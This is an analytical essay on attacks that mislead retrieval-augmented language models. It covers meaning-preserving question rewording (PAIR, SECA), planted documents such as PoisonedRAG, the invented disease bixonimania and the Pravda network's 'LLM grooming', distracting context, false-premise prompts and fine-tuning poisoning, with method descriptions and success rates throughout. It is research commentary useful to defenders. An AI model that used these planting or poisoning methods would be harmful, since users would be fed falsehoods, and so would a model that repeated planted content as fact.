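Rewording a question can mislead a model even when the right answer is in its prompt. Many companies connect a model to a search engine or a file collection so that it does not have to rely on memory. This set-up, retrieval-augmented generation, typically works in four steps:

1. An embedding model converts each document d into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
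2. When a question q arrives, the system converts it into a vector too.
3. The system scores each document by how similar the two vectors are, s(q, d) = sim(f(q), g(d)), where f and g are the two conversions. It then fetches the k documents with the highest scores.
4. The language model reads the question and the fetched documents, and writes an answer.

An attacker can change either the question or the documents. If only the question changes and the documents contain the answer, a model that gives a different answer is being unfaithful to them, because it relies on them too little. Planting a false document exploits nearly the opposite weakness, since a model that relies too much on its documents can report the false one accurately and still state a falsehood.

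### Changing only the question

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio tested the first kind of attack in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*. Their attacker can change the question but not the model or the documents. They also assume that the system fetches the same documents for every wording. A real search engine might not, but the assumption ensures that any new error comes from the language model. The attacker looks for a wording q′ that solves this problem:

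maximise the expected hallucination score of the answer to q′, given the documents, provided that q and q′ each imply the other.

In both attacks, a language model rewrites the question, and a judge model's scores guide the search. PAIR was originally a method for finding jailbreaks, and SECA is the search for equivalent rewordings, adapted to open-ended answers. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, checks both the answer's faithfulness and the question's meaning. The researchers tested five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and five models that they accessed through an online service, using 100 questions from each of three datasets. The table shows the share of faithful answers that the online models gave on one dataset, FaithEval.

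| Model | Original question | After PAIR | After SECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 92% | 50% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 86% | 58% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 84% | 50% | 42% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 82% | 60% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 72% | 48% | 22% |

GPT-5-chat lost the most, 54 percentage points. GPT-5-mini fell by 50 points, from 72% to 22%, the largest drop relative to its starting score. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 2%, as are the same models' results on the other two datasets, so the test probably used 50 questions rather than 100. Even with 50 questions, a 50-point drop is too large to be chance.

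A more thorough search might find wordings that reduce faithfulness further, so the results that Sharma and colleagues describe as a lower bound on the models' faithfulness are better read as an upper bound on their worst-case faithfulness.

Simpler attacks on the open models, which swapped individual tokens, usually changed the question's meaning. With loose limits on the swaps, attacks on two small models almost always produced an unfaithful answer, but the judge rejected 85–100% of them for changing the meaning. With the strictest limit, only 17–20% of attacks succeeded.

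The most effective attack on most of the open models was appending up to three stray tokens to the question. Once, a single letter after the question mark led Llama 3.2 1B to treat a question about an earthquake as multiple choice. The model made up the options and chose a wrong one.

### Attacks that end in an abstention

Many of these successful attacks did not cause hallucinations. Three of the attacks searched for wordings that made the model more likely to reply "Unable to answer", and the judge counted that reply as unfaithful when the documents contained the information. The table shows how often a successful attack led the model to refuse, hedge or claim that it lacked information.

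| Attack | Change to the question | Goal of the search | Successes with an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Swaps tokens | "Unable to answer" | 39.6% |
| AutoDAN | Swaps words for synonyms | "Unable to answer" | 45.5% |
| SECA, open models | Rewrites the question | "Unable to answer" | 56.4% |
| SRA | Adds up to three tokens | Judged hallucination | 33.2% |
| PAIR, open models | Rewrites the question | Judged hallucination | 44.3% |
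| PAIR, other models | Rewrites the question | Judged hallucination | 23.4% |
| SECA, other models | Rewrites the question | Judged hallucination | 22.7% |

Abstentions made up 44.3% of PAIR's successes on the open models even though its search did not target them, so the search goal is not their only cause.

The online models had lower abstention rates, so most of their failures were errors rather than abstentions. If 22.7% of GPT-5-mini's failures on FaithEval were abstentions, about 39 of the 50 lost points would remain after excluding them. Fabricated or unsupported content appeared in 10.7% of SECA's successes on the online models, while faulty reasoning appeared in 28.7%. One failure could have several labels, and the five shares add up to 80.8%, so at least 19% of the failures fitted no category.

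Some of the remaining failures are mistakes by the judge. Two people checked 150 examples. They rejected 11% and 19% of the rewordings the judge had accepted as equivalent, and disagreed with it on 13% and 25% of the answers it had called hallucinations. The checker in the original SECA study did worse.

Some answers are still clearly unfaithful to the supplied document. Gemma 3 1B correctly answered that a German warehouse was originally a granary. When asked about the "initial intent behind the creation" of the same building, it answered that the aim was to transform concrete silo technology. The document mentions that technology as a result of the construction, not its purpose.

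### When the unfaithful answer is true

A second problem with FaithEval is that its documents are deliberately false. The dataset tests whether a model will follow a document that contradicts common knowledge, so an answer that is unfaithful to the document may be factually correct.

In one example, MiniMax M2.1 was given a passage about a facial tumour disease in Tasmanian devils. According to the passage, the disease is non-infectious because it is spread by living cancer cells, not viruses or bacteria. The model first repeated this conclusion. After PAIR reworded the question, the model correctly described the disease as a contagious cancer that spreads by direct contact. Sharma and colleagues list this as a successful attack. The reworded question also asks for something different, the classification of an organism that causes tumours.

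The test reveals a weakness, because a model that ignores its documents is unreliable even when its answer is right. But GPT-5-mini's 50-point drop does not show that false statements rose by 50 points, because some of the attacks on this dataset may have made the answers more accurate. The attacks also succeeded on the other two datasets, which use genuine documents such as company reports.

The column for the original questions shows that the five models followed a false document 72–92% of the time even without any attack on the question. They were probably following instructions, since their refusals use the stock phrase "based on given passages". Still, an attacker who can supply such a system with a false document can expect the model to repeat it.

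### Planting a document

To change an answer, a planted document has to be fetched and then believed:

P(planted answer) = P(document is fetched) × P(model repeats it once fetched).

If the system fetches a planted page for 30% of relevant questions and the model repeats the page's content in 80% of those cases, the attack succeeds on 24% of relevant questions. FaithEval measures only how often the model repeats the content, because the researchers supply the document themselves.

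In PoisonedRAG, the classic attack, each planted document has one part that helps the system find it and another that steers the answer, according to *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a defence against such attacks. An attacker who knows nothing about the search model can repeat the expected question in the first part. With five planted documents per question, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

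That figure applies to conditions that favour the attacker, who knows the question in advance. If the system fetches five documents, all five may also be planted, leaving the model no other evidence. On the open web, a false page must compete with every other page on the subject. Other attacks try to affect a wider range of questions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that a planted document can keep influencing answers across users' sessions as long as it stays in the collection.

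Planted documents have also become harder to recognise. Early versions often contained odd strings of characters produced by a search for high-scoring text. *RAGSentinel* (2026) explains that attackers can now have a language model write a fluent document instead. This weakens filters that check only how a document reads, because the attacker controls the writing.

Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the fetched documents before the language model reads them. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports that reranking makes an attack harder but does not stop it.

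### Hallucination or misplaced trust

Suppose a planted page claims that a new drug cures migraine, and a user asks a chatbot about the drug. The chatbot could respond in several ways:

- It tells the user that the drug cures migraine. This is a factual error, although the answer is faithful to the page.
- It adds that a trial of 400 patients proved this, when the page mentions no trial. This part of the answer is also unfaithful.
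- It reports that one website makes the claim and that no other source supports it. This is true, so it is not a hallucination.

The first two answers are both hallucinations in the broad sense used here, but they need different remedies. The first relies on a bad source, so better selection of sources would help. The second contains information found in no source, and the model might make the same kind of error with a reliable page.

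How much a model should rely on its documents also depends on the system. A chatbot that answers from a company's staff handbook should follow the handbook even where the rules are unusual, while one that searches the open web has to assess which pages are reliable. A single faithfulness score cannot measure both how closely a system follows its documents and how well it assesses their reliability.

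### A fake disease in real chatbots

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested whether public chatbots would repeat claims from planted documents. Her team invented bixonimania, a skin condition in which blue light supposedly turns the eyelids pink. In early 2024 they published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two reports on a preprint server, which hosts research before peer review, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

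The team made the fraud obvious to anyone who read the reports. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly translates as "lying loser". The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a character in *The Simpsons*, for funding from "its work in advanced trickery". It also gives the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which spans green to red.

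The chatbots repeated the claims anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the condition. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that a chatbot given only the symptoms would first suggest conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. It suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

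These answers are factual errors that match the planted documents. Whether they are also unfaithful to those documents depends on how much of the text the models received. The abstract of the second preprint presents the trial as real, and the only obvious clue that it is fake is the mention of two skin types, Q and Z, that do not exist. The disclosure that the participants were made up comes later, in the main text, so a model that received the whole report and still described the disease as real contradicted its source.

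The claim also appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* in November 2024. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients, described bixonimania as an emerging form of darkening around the eyes and cited one of the fake reports. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made the models more likely to treat the disease as real, but she did not test this separately.

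*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. According to Futurism, the retraction notice lists three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease". The preprint server withdrew the second report, by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), on 10 April, almost two years after posting it.

ChatGPT was still inconsistent in March 2026. It told *Nature* that bixonimania was probably made up or pseudoscientific, then described it as real a few days later. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. After *Nature* published its story in April, several chatbots began giving corrected answers. These corrections are poor evidence that the chatbots had become better at spotting fakes, because they could now find articles exposing the hoax.

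### Training or live search

The dates suggest that the chatbots' first false answers came from live search rather than training data. The chatbots repeated the claim within about six weeks of the first blog post, which appeared in mid-March 2024. Developers normally take months to collect new text, train a model on it and release the result, whereas a search engine can index a page within days. Copilot was also part of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Osmanovic Thunström had wanted to show how text passes from the web into training data, and she chose sites that she expected Common Crawl to collect.

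The preprints could have contributed little to the answers in April, because the first went online on 26 April and the second on 6 May. The blog posts were therefore probably enough to produce at least some of the early answers, even though Osmanovic Thunström had expected them to have too few mentions to matter.

By 2026, the reports could have reached a model through search or through training, since they had been online for nearly two years and newer models could have trained on them. ChatGPT's answer changed within a few days, which different search results or randomness in its word choice would explain more easily than new training. Asking the same model the same question with search on and off would have distinguished the two routes, ideally with enough repetitions to measure the randomness.

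The repair depends on whether the chatbot found the falsehood through search or learned it in training. If it came through search, removing the pages or lowering their rank should stop most of the false answers. If the model learned it in training, the falsehood could remain after the pages were gone. The published accounts quote single answers and give no error rates, so they show that a handful of documents can mislead public chatbots about a term nobody else has used, but not how often this happens.

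### Propaganda sites aimed at chatbots

The Pravda network publishes false claims on a far larger scale. Its roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. Its small audience fits that interpretation, with one site drawing fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. People who study the tactic call it "LLM grooming".

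In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit, later said that the chatbots repeated the claims in about one in three responses.

A second audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025, the researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in Manchester and Bern, using four separate sessions per chatbot in each city. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim.

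Several differences could explain the gap between 33% and 5%. The second audit tested fewer chatbots, later and with different prompts. Its researchers also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, for not publishing the full set, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. If the last criticism is right, NewsGuard's figure includes answers that were not hallucinations.

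The lower figure also has a weakness, because its 416 responses come from only 13 prompts. For most chatbots, responses to the same prompt differed in only 3–4% of comparisons, though for Gemini they differed in 17%. Repeating the prompts 32 times therefore adds much less information than testing 416 different claims would. A few harder prompts could have changed the overall rate considerably.

The audit also shows that a model can retrieve a planted page without supporting its claims. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its responses, which works out to 14 of the 21 cases. Yet Copilot produced nearly all of the 34 responses that linked to Pravda sites, and only four of those 34 used the links to support a false claim. About ten presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which can mislead a reader without stating a falsehood.

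At least 17 of the 21 false answers therefore did not cite the network as support. The chatbots may have learned those claims in training, found them on other sites, used a Pravda page without naming it, or agreed with the prompt.

### Planting or a lack of good sources

The second audit blames "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Its main evidence is the kind of prompt that led chatbots to link to Pravda sites.

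| Type of prompt | Responses | Links to Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Claims adapted from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure claims matched to Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

A planted page is most likely to be fetched when few other pages cover the subject, so even a deliberate grooming campaign would succeed mainly with obscure claims. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all types of prompt, but this does not follow. They acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose. The bixonimania team, for example, created one by inventing a word and then filled it with their own documents.

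The pattern limits how much the network can achieve. Publishing millions of articles did not make these chatbots cite it on well-covered subjects. The planted pages would have much influence only if a user asked about an obscure claim and the chatbot accepted the pages. Lawfare treats data voids and deliberate planting as working together, which fits this evidence better than attributing the problem to only one of them.

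Exposing a false story can also fill the gap with better pages for chatbots to find. In an informal test in November 2025, an author at the University of Technology Sydney tried two of the false claims NewsGuard had used, including one that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had banned the social network Truth Social. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both claims and linked to fact-checkers (UTS, 2025). By then the chatbots had eight months of coverage to draw on, so the result does not show that NewsGuard's original figure was wrong.

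A more direct test would repeat the same prompts with the Pravda sites blocked from search. If the false answers disappeared, the planted pages were necessary to produce them, however little other coverage there was. If the chatbots gave the same answers from other sources or from memory, blocking the network would help little.

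## Whether harder tasks make attacks more effective

Chatbots linked to Pravda sites most often when researchers asked about obscure claims, which suggests that attacks work better on hard questions. But questions can be hard for different reasons, and an attack might benefit from only one kind of difficulty. A question may take many steps of reasoning, have its answer buried in hundreds of pages, need specialised knowledge that few documents contain, or come with documents that contradict what the model learned in training.

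Models make more mistakes on hard questions even without an attack. The hallucination rates in the table are invented to illustrate an experiment that varies both the difficulty and the attack.

| | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 2% | 12% |
| Hard questions | 20% | 30% |

The attack adds ten points to the error rate on both easy and hard questions, so it is no more effective on the hard ones, even though their error rate under attack is two and a half times as high. If the error rate on attacked hard questions were 45% instead of 30%, the attack would add 25 points and would be more effective on hard questions. A study that tests only attacked questions provides only the right-hand column of the table, so it cannot distinguish between these cases.

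The comparison also depends on the scale. Even with 45% in the last cell, the attack multiplies the error rate by only 2.25 on hard questions, compared with six on easy ones. Percentage points measure harm better because they reflect the number of additional false answers.

### How errors add up over many steps

If a model makes a mistake on each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in n steps is

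1 − (1 − p)^n.

This is the same formula as for repeated tries at one question. Suppose an attack doubles the error rate per step from 1% to 2%:

| Steps | Tasks with a mistake, no attack | Tasks with a mistake, attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 4.7 points |
| 50 | 39.5% | 63.6% | 24.1 points |
| 200 | 86.6% | 98.2% | 11.6 points |

The attack has the same effect on every step, but it causes five times as many additional failures in 50-step tasks as in five-step tasks. It causes fewer additional failures at 200 steps than at 50, because most 200-step tasks would have failed without it.

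Real errors are not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes when their past mistakes remain in context, and that they do much better when they can see only their most recent turns. The formula gives the chance of a first mistake, which the mistakes that follow from it don't change. If p is an average over all steps, including those after a mistake, the formula will therefore overstate how many tasks fail. It will understate failures if p comes from short tasks and accuracy declines as the context grows.

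Models can also correct themselves. If a model catches half its errors before they matter, its error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% per step, and 22% of 50-step tasks would go wrong instead of 39.5%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, telling models to check their own work did not fully stop earlier mistakes from causing new ones. Letting them reason before each answer does stop this, according to a summary of the research in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026).

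That paper also tested adding extra blocks of text partway through a long task in which the model keeps a written count. The blocks damaged the count far more than they damaged the work within each step. An attacker who can insert text during a task may therefore do the most harm to information the model carries from one step to the next.

Longer answers contain more hallucinations partly for reasons other than length. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) tested models that describe images. Cropping an image to about a third of its area or supplying two sentences of description in the prompt made hallucinations appear earlier in the description. One possible reason is that models start to invent details when they run out of real ones, in which case p depends on how many real details are left to describe.

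### Error rates on long tasks without an attacker

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) contains the largest set of measurements on long documents. The test generates documents from a database, so every correct answer is known in advance. Some questions are about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document leaves out, so any specific answer to them is a fabrication.

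With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best of 35 open models fabricated answers to 1.19% of such questions, while other leading models did so for 5–7%. The fabrication rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, every model tested fabricated more than 10% of the time.

Part of this pattern may come from the choice of models, since only 11 of the 35 could handle 200,000 tokens. GLM 4.5, which fabricated less than 2% of the time at the shortest length, was not one of them. DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate barely changed between the two shorter lengths. It fabricated 6.4–8.4% of answers at 32,000 tokens on one type of hardware and 7.7–9.8% at 128,000 tokens on another.

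*Prompt Design at Scale* tested contexts from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens and found no invented answers to questions about missing facts. Refusals became more common as the context grew. On questions with a false premise, Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 15.4% to 78.8% at 512,000.

Longer contexts did cause some false answers in that study, but on questions whose answers were in the text. With the longest context in one format, Sonnet 5 got a third of these questions wrong. In three-quarters of those failures, it said it lacked the information, so it guessed wrong on about 8% of the questions.

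Long research tasks can also have low hallucination rates. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Deep Data Research benchmark, in which a model explores a large database without a set question. The model writes its own queries, decides when to stop and reports what it found. The databases hold hospital records, company accounts and data from wearable sensors. Annotators checked 1,850 findings from ten models and found hallucinations in an average of 0.6% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 5.7% (Qwen3-Next) of each model's findings.

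These rates count a finding as a hallucination only if it was factually correct but could not be derived from the data the model had seen, which is an unusually narrow definition. For example, some models attributed a change in a company's finances to a real acquisition that the database did not mention. The rates exclude false findings. A separate review of 206 failures did find some, including a downward trend reported as an upward one, but 58% of the failures came from exploring too little. The benchmark therefore shows that models seldom fill gaps with remembered facts during long investigations. It doesn't measure how often they make false statements, and it can't show the effect of length because it has no short version of the same task.

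Current models still do worse on tasks with more steps. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D worlds in which one event mechanically triggers the next. On one task, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and of Claude Fable 5.1 working in Claude Code fell to about a fifth of their short-task level by 13 steps. GPT-6 Astra's score fell less when it worked in OpenAI's Codex tool. These scores measure whether the world works, so a model can score low without stating anything false.

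### Irrelevant facts in maths problems

Testing whether harder tasks make an attack more effective requires varying both task difficulty and attack strength. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* They generated school maths problems that take two to five steps and added one to 15 irrelevant quantities, such as the number of shops on another campus. This is a mild attack because the additions are not false, and the score measures correct reasoning rather than hallucination directly.

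Grok-3-Beta got every step right on 43% of five-step problems with one distractor, but only 19% with 15 distractors. GPT-4.1's share fell from 26% to 2%. If the steps were independent, Grok's figures would correspond to a per-step error rate that rose from 16% to 28%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that distractors do more damage in longer problems. They describe the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors, and report that Grok's δ rises from 0.11 for two-step problems to 0.49 for five-step problems. The second value doesn't fit their accuracy figures. With a δ of 0.49, going from one distractor to 15 would multiply the error rate by 3.8, but it rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4.

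The conclusion probably still holds when the increase in errors is measured in percentage points. An exponent of 0.11 means that errors on two-step problems grew by about a third. Their error rate presumably started below the 57% for the longer problems, so it rose by less than 20 points, compared with 24 for five-step problems. The difference is modest, and compounding across steps could produce it even if distractors affected every step equally.

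A weak model can look resistant because it has few correct answers to lose. In *DAGGER* (2026), distractors cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of maths problems. LLaMA 3 8B lost only 3.2 points on another set, but it had started at 26.4%. Models trained to reason did considerably better, but gave much longer answers. But *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models became less certain as the number of misleading distractors grew, and that a small reasoning model attended more to the distractors when it answered wrongly.

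### False theorems and false professional claims

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, tested models on false premises in much harder mathematics. They altered problems from 2025 competitions so that each asked for a proof of something untrue, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked the changes. They also gave the models the original problems, showing which ones each model could solve.

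On the proof problems, GPT-5 tried to prove the false version 20.8% of the time when it had solved the original and 47.2% of the time when it had not. All 11 models tried to prove false versions more often when they had not solved the original, with averages of 58% for unsolved problems and 40% for solved ones, although the gap was under four points for GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4. Even the small Qwen3-4B usually disproved the false statements when asked to, so inability to see the flaw doesn't fully explain these results.

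This is good evidence that models accept false claims more readily on problems they find hard, but it does not show that the attack causes more errors on those problems. A model that failed the original problem had already given a wrong or incomplete proof without a false claim in the prompt, so the attack could do little to make its answer worse.

*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) sets the difficulty in advance instead. Its 400 questions cover health, finance and law at a basic and an advanced level. Each prompt opens with "As we know" and a confidently stated falsehood, followed by a question. A response passes if it would make a reader realise that the claim was false. The table shows pass rates at the basic and then the advanced level, excluding questions on which at least one model gave a blank or garbled reply. The published percentages, rounded here, imply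 that about 225 questions remained.

| Model | Health | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 94% → 73% | 100% → 88% | 69% → 89% |
| Qwen3-30B | 90% → 76% | 100% → 82% | 84% → 93% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 96% → 91% | 97% → 91% | 100% → 93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% → 73% | 97% → 55% | 59% → 79% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84% → 71% | 95% → 70% | 63% → 79% |
| GPT-5 | 90% → 87% | 100% → 85% | 91% → 96% |

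In health and finance, every model did worse on the advanced questions than on the basic ones, but in law, five of the six did better on the advanced questions. Szelestey and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain common legal myths, which would make some basic questions harder than they look. For example, five models accepted a basic prompt's false premise that police may demand identification from anyone without a reason. Difficulty labels written by people may therefore be a poor guide to what is hard for a model.

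A response also fails if it ignores the false claim, so a failure isn't necessarily a hallucination. One advanced finance prompt makes a false claim about a theory of asset prices and then asks about the cost of capital in different business units. All six models failed it, but a model could answer that question accurately without mentioning the theory. If the advanced finance questions are less closely related to their false claims, the drop in that column may be due more to how the prompts were written than to their difficulty.

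The table also lacks a comparison without the false claims. The researchers made one only for Qwen3-30B, by checking the individual facts in its longer answers. Their score, from 0 to 100, rewards accuracy and giving at least eight facts. On advanced questions, adding the false claim changed the score from 92.7 to 90.1 in health, 86.6 to 87.1 in finance and 83.1 to 82.5 in law. On basic questions, the score went from 80.0 to 79.6 in finance and from 68.7 to 82.7 in law. The basic law increase was the only large change, and it occurred because the false claim led to longer answers with more facts. These results don't suggest that the attack did more damage at the advanced level, but they cover only one model and a fairly small set of questions.

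### Rewording by subject and by document

SECA, which searches for damaging rewordings, allows a cleaner comparison because Liang and colleagues published results for the original and the reworded questions in each of 16 subjects. They conclude that rewording was less effective in subjects that depend on recalling knowledge, such as law, philosophy, chemistry and machine learning, than in those that need reasoning. The table averages their results for five of the seven models, omitting the two Llama-3 models, which often failed on the original questions too.

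| Subject | False on any of 30 tries, original | False on any of 30 tries, reworded | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 7% | 48% | 41 points |
| US history | 5% | 46% | 41 points |
| Mathematics | 15% | 50% | 35 points |
| Philosophy | 2% | 27% | 25 points |
| Chemistry | 6% | 30% | 24 points |
| Machine learning | 5% | 26% | 21 points |
| Law | 3% | 19% | 15 points |

US history doesn't fit the explanation, because it depends on knowledge as much as law does but is level with physics. Its questions tend to include long descriptions, so there is more text to reword and perhaps more room for a small change in meaning. Some of the smaller gaps could also be due to chance, since each subject has only 22 questions on average.

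These results separate the attack's effect from the difficulty of the subject. They provide less evidence about difficult questions, because the researchers kept only those that all seven models had answered correctly, which removed the hardest questions in each subject.

A high starting rate can hide an attack's effect. On a single try at each mathematics question, rewording raised Llama-3-8B's rate of false answers from 8% to 30%. Over 30 tries, the model gave at least one false answer on 73% of the original questions and 70% of the reworded ones, so by that measure rewording appears to have had no effect.

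Sharma and colleagues reworded questions about supplied documents. They also removed the difference in starting rates, by measuring success only on questions that the model had answered faithfully before the attack. Each row of the table averages this success rate over five models. ANAH-v2 has short texts and relatively easy questions, FailSafeQA has long financial documents, and FaithEval has documents that contradict common knowledge.

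| Attack | ANAH-v2 | FailSafeQA | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, open models | 16% | 15% | 31% |
| PAIR, online models | 20% | 18% | 43% |
| SECA, open models | 23% | 32% | 49% |
| SECA, online models | 22% | 27% | 57% |

Every attack succeeded roughly twice as often when the text conflicted with what the model had learned, and this was the largest effect. SECA succeeded more often on long financial documents than on the easy texts, but PAIR did not, so the evidence on length is weak. Abstentions count as successes here, and the published results break them down by attack but not by dataset, so different refusal rates could explain part of the gap between datasets.

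Another explanation for the FaithEval results is that the models were already close to failing before the attacks. The online models answered 72–92% of FaithEval's original questions faithfully, compared with 100% of ANAH-v2's. Many of the faithful answers may have been so marginal that any change of wording would have made them unfaithful.

Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Llama 3 family, faithfulness to the financial documents with the original question wording rose with model size, from 66% at 1 billion parameters to 94% at 8 billion. SECA's success rate was about the same for both models, at 33% and 34%. On FaithEval, its success rate rose from 35% for the smallest model to 61% for the largest.

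## Whether thin training coverage makes a model easier to mislead

The rewording attacks by Sharma and colleagues succeeded about twice as often when the supplied document contradicted what the models had learned. An attack's success may therefore depend on how well the model learned the fact in training. If so, the same attack should displace the correct answer more often when the fact was rare in the training data, absent from it or contradicted in it than when many documents stated it consistently.

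### Why a rare fact should be easier to displace

A model that has read a fact many times usually gives the true answer a much higher probability than any false one. For a rare fact the gap is smaller, so a push of the same size is more likely to reverse it. Suppose a model must choose between one true answer and one false one, and an attack lowers the difference between their log-probabilities by 3, whatever the fact. This divides the odds in favour of the true answer by about 20. With invented starting rates, the results would be:

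| Fact in the training data | False answers before the attack | False answers after it |
|---|---|---|
| Common and consistent | 0.1% | 2% |
| Common, but a tenth of documents contradict it | 10% | 69% |
| Rare | 20% | 83% |
| Absent | 50% | 95% |

The attack is equally strong in every row on the log scale, but it raises the error rate by two percentage points for the common fact and 63 for the rare one. The increase for the absent fact is only 45 points because the model was already wrong half the time. The second row shows that a fact can appear in thousands of documents and still be vulnerable if the documents disagree.

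Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that scaling has improved average performance but that failures on rare knowledge persist.

### Why a model might abstain instead

The example leaves out cases where the model declines to answer. Suppose the model answers every question about the common fact but declines 30% of questions about the rare fact and 90% about the absent one. If the attack doesn't change those shares, the model will state the falsehood in 2%, 58% and 9.5% of its responses respectively. Facts with thin coverage, rather than those with none, would then be the most vulnerable.

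Some models abstain under attack. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tested six models on documents containing planted answers. GPT-5-mini mostly abstained, while open models such as Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 often repeated the planted answer to questions from Natural Questions. However, this comparison is between models, not between rare and common facts.

An attack can also make a model less likely to abstain. Jung and Gonen found that a question can do this by assuming that an invented term is real. Planted documents like those in the bixonimania hoax can also do it, because the model might have declined to answer without the information they supply.

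### Two poisoning studies that disagree

Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, found that a model was easier to mislead about obscure topics than popular ones, as the hypothesis predicts. They took true texts and changed one detail in each, such as the year Nvidia was founded. The texts covered ten pairs of topics, each matching a popular topic with an obscure one from the same field, such as Nvidia with Lattice Semiconductor. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions and answers made from the altered texts.

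With 200 poisoned samples, the error rate rose by 34.9 percentage points for the popular topics and 53.6 for the obscure ones. (The 54.6% in the paper's abstract is a relative difference.) The obscure topics probably already had a higher error rate, which left less room for it to rise. That makes the gap more convincing. The gap remained when clean text outnumbered the poison by 49 or 99 to one, but the clean text came from general Wikipedia articles, so little of it would have contradicted the planted details.

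Churina and colleagues found the opposite in their experiment with continual pretraining. Models shifted further towards the falsehood on concrete, high-frequency facts than on specialised or time-specific ones. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

| | Churina and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Well-established general knowledge | Popular and obscure topics in the same field |
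| Training text | About 920 passages per fact | Up to 250 poisoned samples |
| Measure | Log-probability of the true answer minus that of the false one | Rise in the share of wrong answers |
| More vulnerable | Common facts | Obscure facts |

The most important detail is that Churina and colleagues deliberately chose well-established facts. Even the specialised ones probably appear in many documents, so the experiment compares common facts with very common ones.

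The dose was also much larger than in the other study. When all 920 passages about a fact are false, they may overwhelm any advantage the fact had at the start. A smaller dose is more likely to reveal differences in resistance.

The measures can also give different results for the same model. A log-probability difference of −2 makes the false answer about seven times as likely as the true one, and a difference of −7 makes it about 1,100 times as likely. The second looks like a far larger shift, but in both cases a model choosing between the two answers will usually give the false one.

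Churina and colleagues' ranking of questions may also depend more on the questions themselves than on the poisoning. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the same five questions had the worst scores whether 10% or 50% of the passages were false. One of them asks for the rubber object that hockey players hit, with "puck" as the true answer and "ball" as the false one. "Ball" is a much more common word, which could give it an advantage even when 90% of the passages give "puck" as the answer.

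Peng and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence on the hypothesis, but it also has weaknesses. They measured popularity by Google searches and Wikipedia page views instead of counting training documents. People may look up a company often even if few documents give its founding date. Ten pairs is also a small sample, especially since the choice of target can matter for other reasons. In *PoisonBench* (2024), which tested attacks that inserted chosen content into answers, success varied between target entities within the same model.

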